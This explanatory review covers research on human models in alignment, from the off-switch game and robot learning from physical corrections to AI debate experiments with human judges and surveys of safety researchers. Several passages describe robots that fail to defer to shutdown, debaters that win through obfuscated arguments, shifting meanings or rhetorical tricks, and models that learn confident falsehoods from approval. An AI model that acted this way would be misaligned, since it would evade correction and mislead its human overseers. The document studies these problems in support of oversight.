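Designers should therefore expect people to behave inefficiently at times in order to teach. How people teach is a question for psychologists, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes a way to solve the game with cognitive models of people. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported gains over ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in a simulated kitchen, but acknowledged that the method was still far from handling the real world.

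### Why an unsure robot accepts correction

The same group used the game to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to stop it.

Suppose a robot is about to tidy a desk by throwing away a pile of papers. It calculates a 60 per cent chance that this helps the owner, worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that it harms her, worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she always decides correctly, it throws the papers away only when that helps, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot whose only aim is to help her therefore does best by waiting.

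Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. If p is the probability that the action helps, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is better when

e < 1 − p

The robot should defer if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If p is 0.6, it should defer to anyone who is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time, but if p is 0.95, that threshold falls to 5 per cent.

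Sometimes a robot is right not to wait for human approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot with a wrong model of a competent adult can also fail to wait, even when waiting is better. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that its action is right, and it assumes its owner makes errors 10 per cent of the time when her true rate is 1 per cent. It calculates a value of 8.5 for waiting and 9 for acting, so it acts, although the true value of waiting is 9.4. If it assumes she presses the switch at random, it never gains by waiting, because her decision carries no information.

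Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that an error in the robot's model of the reward can also remove its reason to accept correction. *Human Control* (2023) makes the conditions more precise, proving that such a robot respects shutdown requests if, among other things, the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and the robot knows what the human has observed. The second condition fails if a user smells gas before the robot detects it. Researchers still disagree about what to require. The definition in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops an earlier rule that a machine must not cause its own shutdown, because encouraging a shutdown may be desirable if the machine's actions would lead to catastrophe.

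### Pushing a robot arm

An off switch lets a person say only yes or no, while a push can also show what she wants changed. Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. They give way for safety and then return to their planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treated each push as evidence about the goal. After a push, their robot compares the path it had planned with the path the person seems to want, and updates each weight:

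new weight = old weight − α × (feature on corrected path − feature on planned path)

Suppose the weight is a penalty on the mug's height, α is 0.05, and a push lowers the mug from 40 to 30 cm. The penalty rises by 0.5, so the robot keeps the mug lower for the rest of the task.

In their first experiment, ten people used both kinds of robot. An arm with seven joints carried a cup but either tilted it, held it too high, or passed over a laptop. People pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time, and its path was closer to the right one. All three differences were large compared with the variation between trials (p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding at 5.1 and the ordinary robot's at 1.7. They didn't find the learning robot any more predictable, and one said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

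A second experiment, with twelve people, dealt with accidental corrections. Someone who pushes a robot's arm down towards the table often tilts the cup by accident, and a robot that learns from every part of the push learns the tilt too. The researchers compared this robot with one that updated only the feature that had changed most. When people had to correct both height and tilt, the second robot learned the goal better. When they had to correct only the height, the results were mixed, and the second robot's final estimate for height was worse.

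In both experiments the researchers chose the goal and showed participants the path to teach. They needed to know the right answer to measure the robot's error, but this meant the studies measured how well people can pass on a goal they have been given. Someone at home may not know exactly what she wants until the robot gets it wrong. The participants were aged 18 to 34, and all but one had a technical background.

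Later researchers expanded the kinds of evidence a robot can use. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, found that people conveyed their goals best when the robot interpreted several pushes together, since an early push may only prepare for a later one. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) treats changes to the robot's surroundings as corrections.

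### When the human model is wrong

People's mistakes are often systematic, but the exponential model treats them as random noise. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that knew the bias with one that assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed the robot's inferences far more than the biases did. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead takes a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a much larger one further off. The robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her.

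A robot can also be wrong about what options a person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she compared the two on their merits infers that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst for their real goal among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot infers the opposite goal.

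No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters how much a given error in the model changes the goal a robot infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a model can be almost correct in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong goal. Their proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the robot observes, which is unlikely in practice.

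The good news holds if behaviour changes smoothly with the goal. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more valuable to her. In that case,

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

The constant c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the goal. Halving the model's error halves this limit on the squared distance from the true weights, so the limit on the distance itself shrinks by about 29 per cent.

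Hong and colleagues tested this in simulations and with people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and a robot had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a robot with a human model based on near-perfect flying got the position wrong. As the researchers changed the model in steps to be closer to how the volunteers flew, the robot's estimate improved steadily, with no sudden large errors.

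This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the robot had to infer only a single number and the researchers merged all ten players into one average pilot. An engineer also can't use the limit to find out how wrong a particular robot is, since she would need to know the person's true behaviour to calculate it.

### Can a robot learn people's biases from behaviour alone?

One way to get a better human model would be to have the robot learn people's biases along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a goal plus a *planner*, which turns the goal into actions and includes all her biases. Different pairs can produce identical behaviour. Take a woman who burns her toast most mornings:

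| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Golden toast | Sensibly, but she forgets the toaster |
| Exactly the toast she makes each day | Perfectly |
| Anything but the toast she makes | She always does the worst thing for herself |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

Observing more breakfasts won't help, because the result holds even if the robot can already predict everything the person will do. The robot still can't rule out that she has a goal for which its help would be at least half as bad as the worst possible.

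When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. The last three explanations need little more than a description of what she does, while the sensible one also needs an account of when and why she forgets. Its exact reverse, in which she has the opposite goal and the opposite planner, is about as simple. They proved the claims about the strange explanations for any reasonable measure of simplicity. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and support this with evidence such as cultural differences in how people explain the same behaviour.

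People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and think a few of them might be enough for a robot to infer human goals. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the result, this is difficult without prior knowledge.

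Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, but their finding is compatible with the impossibility result because they assume that the data would identify the goal if the human model were right. This assumption sets aside the ambiguity in the toast example. A robot can't get its human model from behaviour alone, but if it gets a reasonably good one from another source, small errors in the model will probably do only limited harm.

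In human-subject research, psychologists can measure how people's actions depart from a goal because they gave the volunteers that goal and already know what it is. This assumes that the volunteers are really trying to do what they were asked, but that is a much weaker assumption than assuming that people are rational.

### From a puzzling push to a requirement

A robot can also use its model of the human to detect when its features leave out something the user cares about. Suppose a user pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot's features cover only speed, height and distance from the laptop, so no combination of weights explains the push. An ordinary learning robot picks the least bad explanation and changes its behaviour to match.

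Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot estimate β instead of fixing it. If a person's actions look nearly random under every goal the robot knows, she probably has a goal it doesn't know. For a push, the robot calculates the gentlest one that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares the effort:

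estimated β ∝ 1 / (effort² − least effort²)

If she pushes straight down and the mug goes lower, she wastes hardly any effort, so β is high. If she pushes mostly sideways and the mug happens to drop a little, β is low. The robot then multiplies its usual update by the probability that it has understood the push. If that probability is 0.1, the 10 cm correction described earlier would raise the height penalty by only 0.05.

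Twelve people tested this method on a real robot arm. When they corrected something that the robot's features didn't cover, its path ended up closer to the correct one than the path of a robot with a fixed β (p = 0.001), and they reported less unintended learning. When the features did cover it, the two robots performed equally well. Participants didn't feel that the new robot understood them any better, which is reasonable because it had only avoided learning the wrong thing.

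Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask when β is low for every goal. An engineer might write:

*If the estimated β of a correction is below ε for every goal the robot can represent, the arm shall slow to 100 mm/s within 0.5 seconds and ask the user what to change.*

Testers can check this by giving volunteers some goals that the robot knows and some that it doesn't. The system might pass if it asks after at least 90 of 100 corrections it can't explain, and after no more than 10 of 100 that it can. Somebody has to choose these figures and ε together, because a robot that asks more readily will also interrupt more often. Engineers can't simply copy ε from another robot, because β depends on how they scale the weights.

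The same researchers also suggest that an assistive robot could ignore a push it can't explain and carry on. That seems riskier, because a person may be pushing the arm away from something the robot can't detect. At least an emergency stop should work regardless of what the robot infers.

The requirement would still miss some misunderstandings. In a separate test, twelve people guided the arm to keep the coffee away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. Some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered, so it would not have asked. The robot could make the opposite mistake with a user who has a tremor, because her pushes waste effort even when it has correctly identified her goal. The twelve people in the main experiment were aged 18 to 30, so the written rationale for ε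 should specify whose pushes were used to set it.

These arms used at most a few features, all chosen by researchers. Engineers have since begun to control robots with large models trained on text, images and recorded movements. Such a model may already represent a feature nobody listed, such as fragility, and so could explain more of what people do. But Bobu and colleagues warned that misunderstandings are harder to detect when a robot can represent more goals, because one of them is more likely to fit a push by accident. The robot may then need many more corrections to detect that none of its goals is right. Researchers would also need to retest a value of ε set on a three-feature arm.

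## Human judges and AI debate

Developers of language models also use people's behavior to learn what they want. They typically show people two answers to a question, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the ones people chose. If people tend to choose confident wrong answers over hesitant right ones, the model learns to give wrong answers confidently.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that this makes human error a safety problem. People have biases, lack expert knowledge, and can follow only so much of a long argument. Irving and Askell expected the problem to grow as AI improves, because more capable systems do harder tasks and can be wrong in less obvious ways. This can happen without intent to deceive, because a system that learns only from people's approval may have no notion of truth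 apart from what people approve of.

In 2019 no AI could hold a serious argument in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the AI's part in debates. This was similar to the Georgia Tech experiment in which a hidden researcher steered the evacuation robot, except that everyone would know a person was playing the AI. Such an experiment requires no machine learning, but it does require someone who knows how to design experiments on people, and most AI safety researchers had no training in that.

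The paper's title is broader than its request. A cognitive scientist who had looked for this kind of work later objected that it suits only a narrow group, roughly people with a doctorate in computational cognitive science who can program and have run large experiments. She was a good match by her field's standards, but still estimated that there were at most two such jobs a year. Her objection is a fair description of the jobs, and most of the experiments since 2019 have been of this narrow kind. But Irving and Askell also named economics, political science and law as relevant, and some of their questions, such as which moral disagreements would persist after careful reflection, go well beyond laboratory psychology.

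### How debate works

The paper focuses on debate, which Irving and two colleagues had proposed in 2018. Debate is a form of *scalable oversight*, a set of methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and argue about them, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system gains only when the other loses, so over many debates both learn to make whatever arguments win.

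In Irving and Askell's example, a user asks where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first system objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, so she chooses Bali. She might never have thought of the passport herself, but she only has to judge whether the last claim settles the matter. If that claim were false, the first system could point her to the passport office's website and win. This discourages the second system from making false claims that she can check.

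This debate explored only one line of argument. It is evidence about the arguments that weren't made only if both systems argue well, because a good debater with a better argument for Alaska would have used it.

Training on debates makes sense only if the arguments that convince people most are generally the true ones. Irving and Askell thought this might hold for judges above some level of ability and fail for those below it. Having two systems point out her mistakes would help a judge who is willing to change her mind, but one who likes to have her prejudices confirmed would train the systems to confirm them. Irving and Askell didn't know which group most people belong to, and they described the threshold as only an intuition.

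### OpenAI's early debates

Irving and Askell had already tried debate informally. In one game, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them had to lie about which it was. They could draw rectangles on the image to support their claims, but the judge saw only the rectangles and, at the end, one pixel from each debater. The honest player usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions until a single pixel could settle it. But the judge could also catch the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to list details, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI might not find this hard, so a result that depended on it might not carry over to AI debaters.

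Irving and Askell also held debates on theoretical computer science with lay judges. In one, the layperson in the room believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never discovered. For the next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be a lie. All the judges identified the honest debater, but Irving and Askell offered this as an illustration, not as data.

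OpenAI's later debates between people revealed two ways for a dishonest debater to win, according to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). One was to use ambiguous words and change their meaning when challenged. As a remedy, Barnes and Christiano (2020) proposed *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The earlier copy can't choose a meaning to suit later arguments. Researchers can save a copy of an AI system at any point but can't copy a person, so cross-examination is hard to test in human debates.

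The other problem was the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a flaw that is hard to find. Suppose a dishonest debater presents 50 plausible steps, one of them false, and neither side knows which. If the honest debater may challenge only one step, they have a 1 in 50 chance of picking the false one, and challenging a correct step makes the argument look stronger. The honest debater can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument with 50 steps.

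Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) worked out conditions under which a new form of debate avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments, but UK AISI lists that form as untested. Irving has said that the experiments since OpenAI's were too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Good results in those experiments are therefore not evidence that debaters can't win with such arguments.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

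Parrish and colleagues (2022) used QuALITY, a collection of long texts with difficult comprehension questions. People who knew a text wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer, and judges who had not read all of it chose between them. Short extracts from the text made the judges more accurate, but the arguments did not, even with a second round of rebuttals.

Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same kind of question but longer debates. Human debaters could read the text, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time. They were right 74 per cent of the time in the comparison condition, *consultancy*, where a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half of the time and the judge could ask questions.

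In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who answered without help. Accuracy also rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This is encouraging because greater persuasiveness could have helped the debater arguing for the wrong answer as much as its opponent, or more.

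### Studies of 2025 and 2026

The judges of these hidden texts had no reason to care about the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), instead asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, recruiting some who shared the scientific consensus and some who were sceptical of it. Debate mainly helped those who shared the consensus, although it also reduced overconfidence among the sceptics.

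For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on technical subjects that few laypeople know, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the basic version, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

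| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise of 16 points in the second row probably overstates the benefit of debate. These judges started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of the rise could be a return to the average. The percentages also imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so the gap of nine points between their final scores could easily be chance. But another group rose from 52 to 63 per cent after reading a debate, which makes a real effect more likely, although that rise was not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

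In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway a judge when the evidence stays the same. They had language models argue about who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. A rewrite might lengthen the speeches, add jargon or fallacious reasoning, or repeatedly return to an early claim. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

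The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. No single trick had a significant effect, because too few people saw each one. Only 30 per cent of participants could say which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to choose that side. The researchers had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary trick would probably have less effect. But a system trained on millions of verdicts could find more effective tricks.

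Judges in the same study were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so each figure comes from a different pair of stories, and the pair with the higher figure may have been easier.

### Why the results differ

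Researchers disagree partly because they compare debate with different baselines. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly. Someone who accepts all its answers is right 90 per cent of the time. If researchers instead tell the model to argue for the wrong answer half the time, that person is right only 50 per cent of the time. A debate that brings judges to 75 per cent accuracy would look bad compared with the first baseline but very good compared with the second.

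Michael, Khan and their colleagues used the second kind of adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that used the first kind, a strong model that people could freely consult. Giving the judges extra assistance had no overall advantage over free consultation, and the researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had done better. The appropriate comparison depends on the danger. An adviser that is wrong half the time doesn't represent today's models well on ordinary questions, but oversight matters most when a model may be misleading people.

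It also matters whether the judge lacks information or skill. A judge who hasn't read a story lacks information, and a genuine quotation gives her some that she can rely on even if she trusts neither debater. But if she has a whole proof and can't follow it, she lacks skill, and she learns nothing new from a quoted line.

Most of the evidence on skill comes from AI judges. Carro and colleagues summarise it as showing that debate between models does not consistently beat a judge's own answer when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Their own human judges faced something between a gap in skill and a gap in information, because they lacked knowledge of the subject but had no source to check the debaters' claims against. The 28-point gain in Khan's study is therefore a poor guide to how well people could supervise a system that writes proofs or code beyond their ability. *Debate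 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in ability, but success in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

### From the experiments to a procedure

A developer who wants to train a model on debates has to specify how people will judge them. The experiments suggest some requirements:

| Choice | Evidence | Possible requirement |
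|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Separate votes did best in Carro and colleagues' experiments, and discussion added nothing | Seven people shall judge each debate without conferring |
| What they may check | Genuine extracts helped judges who had not read the text | Software shall confirm that each quotation matches its source |
| How long arguments may be | In Liu and colleagues' study, the longer-winded side seemed to gain | No turn shall exceed 100 words |
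| Who speaks first | Accuracy differed by 22 points, though the stories also differed | Half of the judges shall see each side first |

A majority vote of seven judges is modestly more accurate than a single judge. If each judge is right 57.6 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of seven is right 66 per cent of the time, and it takes about 70 judges to reach 90 per cent. Voting also makes bad judgement worse, as Irving and Askell warned. If each judge is right only 41 per cent of the time, a majority of seven is right 31 per cent of the time. In practice the errors won't be independent, because all the judges read the same misleading argument.

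Changing the speaking order has a similar limit. If order caused the difference in the detective stories, showing each side first to half of the judges would remove the advantage, but average accuracy would still be 52 per cent. *Can we trust the judge* proposes to model debate judges with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell true from false and how strongly they favour one answer. Balancing the order corrects for favouring one answer but doesn't improve judges' ability to tell true from false.

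The 100-word limit keeps judges attentive and prevents padding, but it also restricts the honest debater, because 100 words are too few to explain what is wrong with a 50-step argument. Irving and Askell capped a whole debate at 3,000 words and wanted judges to finish in 15 to 20 minutes, which gives debaters more room but requires more patience from judges.

A developer could also discard verdicts that the judges doubt. In Carro and colleagues' data, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent when they kept only verdicts that judges gave a confidence rating of at least 85 out of 100. This left 28 per cent of the verdicts, so a developer would need to collect about 3,600 to keep 1,000.

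Cost is probably not the main obstacle to using human judges. Irving and Askell thought training might need millions of short interactions with people. A million debates, each judged by seven people for 15 minutes, would take 1.75 million hours of work. At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid, this comes to about $32 million, too much for a psychology department but not for a leading AI company. AI judges would be cheaper but less predictable. In Carro's experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent.

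The procedure also needs an acceptance criterion, such as the majority choosing the true answer to at least 90 of 100 questions whose answers the testers know. But developers need debate for questions whose answers nobody knows, and a judge who is good at detective stories may be bad at assessing a new safety technique. Irving and Askell listed this as an open question in 2019, and it remains open after these experiments.

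### The UK institute's agenda and the 2026 workshop

UK AISI took many of its questions from Irving and Askell. It asks, for example, whether developers should give more weight to confident judges, whether discussion improves verdicts, how much time judges need, and whether people rely too much or too little on AI assistants. It also wants researchers to run oversight methods with people playing the AI's role when models can't yet do so, as Irving and Askell had proposed.

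Another part of the agenda concerns people who check the actions of an AI system that might be working against its developers. Nearly everything they see will be harmless, so they will find it hard to stay attentive, as Uber's test operator did. The agenda proposes trials of ways to keep them attentive.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues make the general case for such work in *AI alignment is a human problem*. They identify five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. Voudouris and colleagues also proposed a half-day workshop, *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), for the 48th annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, with six talks and a discussion of which experiments would help most. One of their four questions concerned construct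 validity: what does human feedback measure? They argue that cognitive science has so far had little influence on how companies build frontier AI, and they offer an agenda for changing this but no results.

This work now has some funding. In February 2026, UK AISI (2026) announced 60 grants from its Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants can be as large as £1 million, but the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The project also covers fields other than cognitive science, so the amount that went to studies of human judges can't be worked out from the total. The clearest findings so far on the agenda's questions are Carro's on groups, where voting helped and discussion did not.

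### Designing around human error

In 2019 Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who outperform many professionals. Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist and has since co-founded the nonprofit Resolution, later put more emphasis on changing the debate procedure. In an October 2025 talk, which *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* describes, he said that human intelligence "stays roughly fixed" while AI improves. Tools and institutions can extend what people can do, but much more slowly. If so, training judges may help for a while, but a safe procedure has to work despite their mistakes.

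Irving had described one such procedure that May in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. It assumes that judges answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues for a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may declare some of the judges' answers unreliable and replace them with his own, as long as he does this for no more than a fraction ε of all questions. Alice wins only if her argument still holds after Bob's replacements.

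Suppose Alice claims that a program can't delete a user's files, and her only support is a reviewer's opinion of one function. Bob overrules the reviewer and wins. Alice needs independent support, for example that the program has no permission to delete anything. But Bob may be allowed to overrule too many answers, as a reader of the proposal pointed out. If there are a million possible questions and ε is 1 per cent, he can overrule 10,000 answers. Those could include every answer relevant to this program, and Alice could then win only if she didn't need the judges at all.

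The value of ε also depends on which questions it covers. People might be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally encounter, but debaters trained to win may steer them towards unusual ones. If half the questions in a debate come from that 1 per cent, the judges are wrong half the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same danger for AI systems that do safety research, where training concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

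A procedure that tolerates human error therefore still depends on experiments with people, to estimate how often judges are wrong and about what. One way is to give a sample of questions to teams of experts with plenty of time and count how often ordinary judges disagree with the experts, though this works only for questions that experts can answer.

Another way to set ε, suggested in the discussion of the proposal, is to raise it until the AI stops making progress on useful work and then reduce it a little. The person who suggested this in a reply conceded that it "isn't amazing". The method bases a safety limit on how much caution a developer can apply before the AI stops being useful, as if a factory set the force limit for its robot arms by how fast the production line needed to run.

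## How often the disciplines work together, and what stops them

In 2019 Irving and Askell thought few AI safety researchers were trained to run studies on people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers how often they collect data from people and what stops them from doing it more. They surveyed 93 people who described their work as research on safe or ethical AI, and interviewed 17 of them.

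Thirty-two of the 93 were technical researchers, who train and test models or work on alignment. Another 26 were sociotechnical researchers, from fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction, and 25 worked on governance, including law and economics. The other ten worked on philosophy and ethics, a group too small for most of the statistical comparisons.

Bo and colleagues recruited respondents mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The conference is meant to bring different fields together, so it probably attracts people who already like working across them. Only seven respondents worked in industry.

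### Practice and aspiration

In their survey, Bo and colleagues asked people how often they did human-subject research, from "never" to "always", and whether they would include it in their work, from "definitely not" to "definitely". They repeated both questions for particular kinds of study, such as interviews, laboratory experiments and fieldwork. They scored each answer from 0 to 4 and subtracted the score for practice (the first question) from the score for aspiration (the second).

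Sociotechnical researchers scored higher than technical and governance researchers on both scales. Every group wanted to do more of every kind of study than it was doing. Overall, respondents wanted to do fieldwork more than laboratory work.

Bo and colleagues conclude that researchers value human studies more than they carry them out. This is probably true, but subtracting the frequency rating from the usefulness rating is weak evidence for it, because the two scales measure different things. A psychologist who thinks experiments are definitely useful and runs one in half of her projects would have a gap of about 2, even if her other projects don't need one. The differences between disciplines are more reliable, since everybody answered the same questions.

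The survey also described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be for studying each. For the risk that coding assistants erode programmers' skills, for example, the methods included testing a company's employees over several years and running a large automated benchmark. Adding up the effects in Bo and colleagues' statistical model gives the following preferences for human over non-human methods, in points on a five-point scale:

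| Risk | Sociotechnical | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (high risk, current) | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction (high risk, future) | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills (low risk, current) | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Loss of minority languages (low risk, future) | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Bo and colleagues' claim that technical researchers "undervalue" human research assumes that the sociotechnical researchers' ratings are the right ones. By these estimates, technical researchers preferred human methods for one of the four risks, were close to neutral on two, and preferred non-human methods for the last. The differences between risks may also come from the particular methods offered, because the survey had only one example of each type of risk. For human extinction, where a field study is impossible, the survey offered interviews with teams that had deployed powerful AI systems.

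### What stops researchers from studying people

Respondents rated how much each barrier on a list had affected them, again from 0 to 4. Lack of time had the highest average (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). Doubts about whether human studies are robust or useful averaged only 1.2.

Technical and sociotechnical researchers gave those doubts the same rating, 1.1. They differed much more on practical matters:

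| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about how to do human studies | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Difficulty with ethics rules | 1.6 | 0.7 |

This looks more like a lack of training than a rejection of human evidence. However, respondents may find it easier to admit that they lack time than that they lack interest, and people who have never considered a human study can't say what stopped them from doing one.

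One interviewee had to abandon a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant, because it would have cost about $300,000. Another put the cost of computational work at "less than a thousand dollars per paper". These figures come from only two people and compare an expensive kind of human study with a cheap kind of computer study. At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid their debate judges, an hour from each of their 369 participants would cost about $6,600. That is still several times the cost of the computational paper, and it leaves out the researchers' time. An interviewee described a colleague who ran large human studies and wanted to go back to benchmarks, which give a good result in a few months.

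A researcher who needed participants with very specific qualifications had to restart recruitment several times because scammers kept answering the advertisement. Non-profit organisations and companies often have no ethics committee to approve a study, so a manager at one non-profit pays for student fellowships at universities, which do have them.

Worries about careers and publication ranked low in the survey, but some junior researchers felt them strongly. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn" human questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical research group feared that if she ran human studies, colleagues would think she was in the group only because of her sex.

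These accounts come from people who wanted to do human research or were at least curious about it. Ten of the 17 interviewees had direct or related experience of it, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteered were probably already sympathetic. They expect a sample with more sceptics would have shown larger differences between disciplines. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why interested researchers give up than of why others never start.

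### Human-washing

Bo and colleagues don't want conferences to respond by making human studies compulsory. They use the term *human-washing* for research that includes people superficially, so that it wrongly appears to rest on evidence about people. If reviewers expected a human study in every safety paper, an author could show a chatbot to twenty students and report that they found it trustworthy. This would satisfy the reviewers without showing whether the chatbot deserved the students' trust.

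Some interviewees thought existing studies already had problems like this. One described randomised trials of people working with AI as "really methodologically poorly designed". Another complained about how researchers measure trust in AI, which is a problem of construct validity.

A small sample alone does not make a study human-washing. One interviewee pointed out that a researcher can learn a lot from ten people by asking the right questions. It is probably better to judge a study by whether the answers could have changed its conclusion than by the number of participants, but the number is easier for a reviewer with a checklist to check.

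### Who writes papers with whom

Human-subject research doesn't always involve collaboration between disciplines, since a psychologist can run an experiment without an engineer. Bo and colleagues asked researchers how often they worked with other research areas. Technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration than sociotechnical and governance researchers, though 77 of the 93 respondents said they belonged to more than one area.

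Publication records are a check on self-reports. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, leaving 6,442.

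Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it had keywords from only one of their two lists, and as mixed if it had keywords from both. Only 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost evenly between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined. Their co-author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

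Their main result is a *homophily* of 83.1 per cent. Homophily is the share of links between co-authors that join two people from the same group. The published percentages imply that, of every 1,000 links, about 469 joined two safety researchers, 362 joined two ethics researchers, and 169 joined one of each:

(469 + 362) / 1,000 = 83.1%
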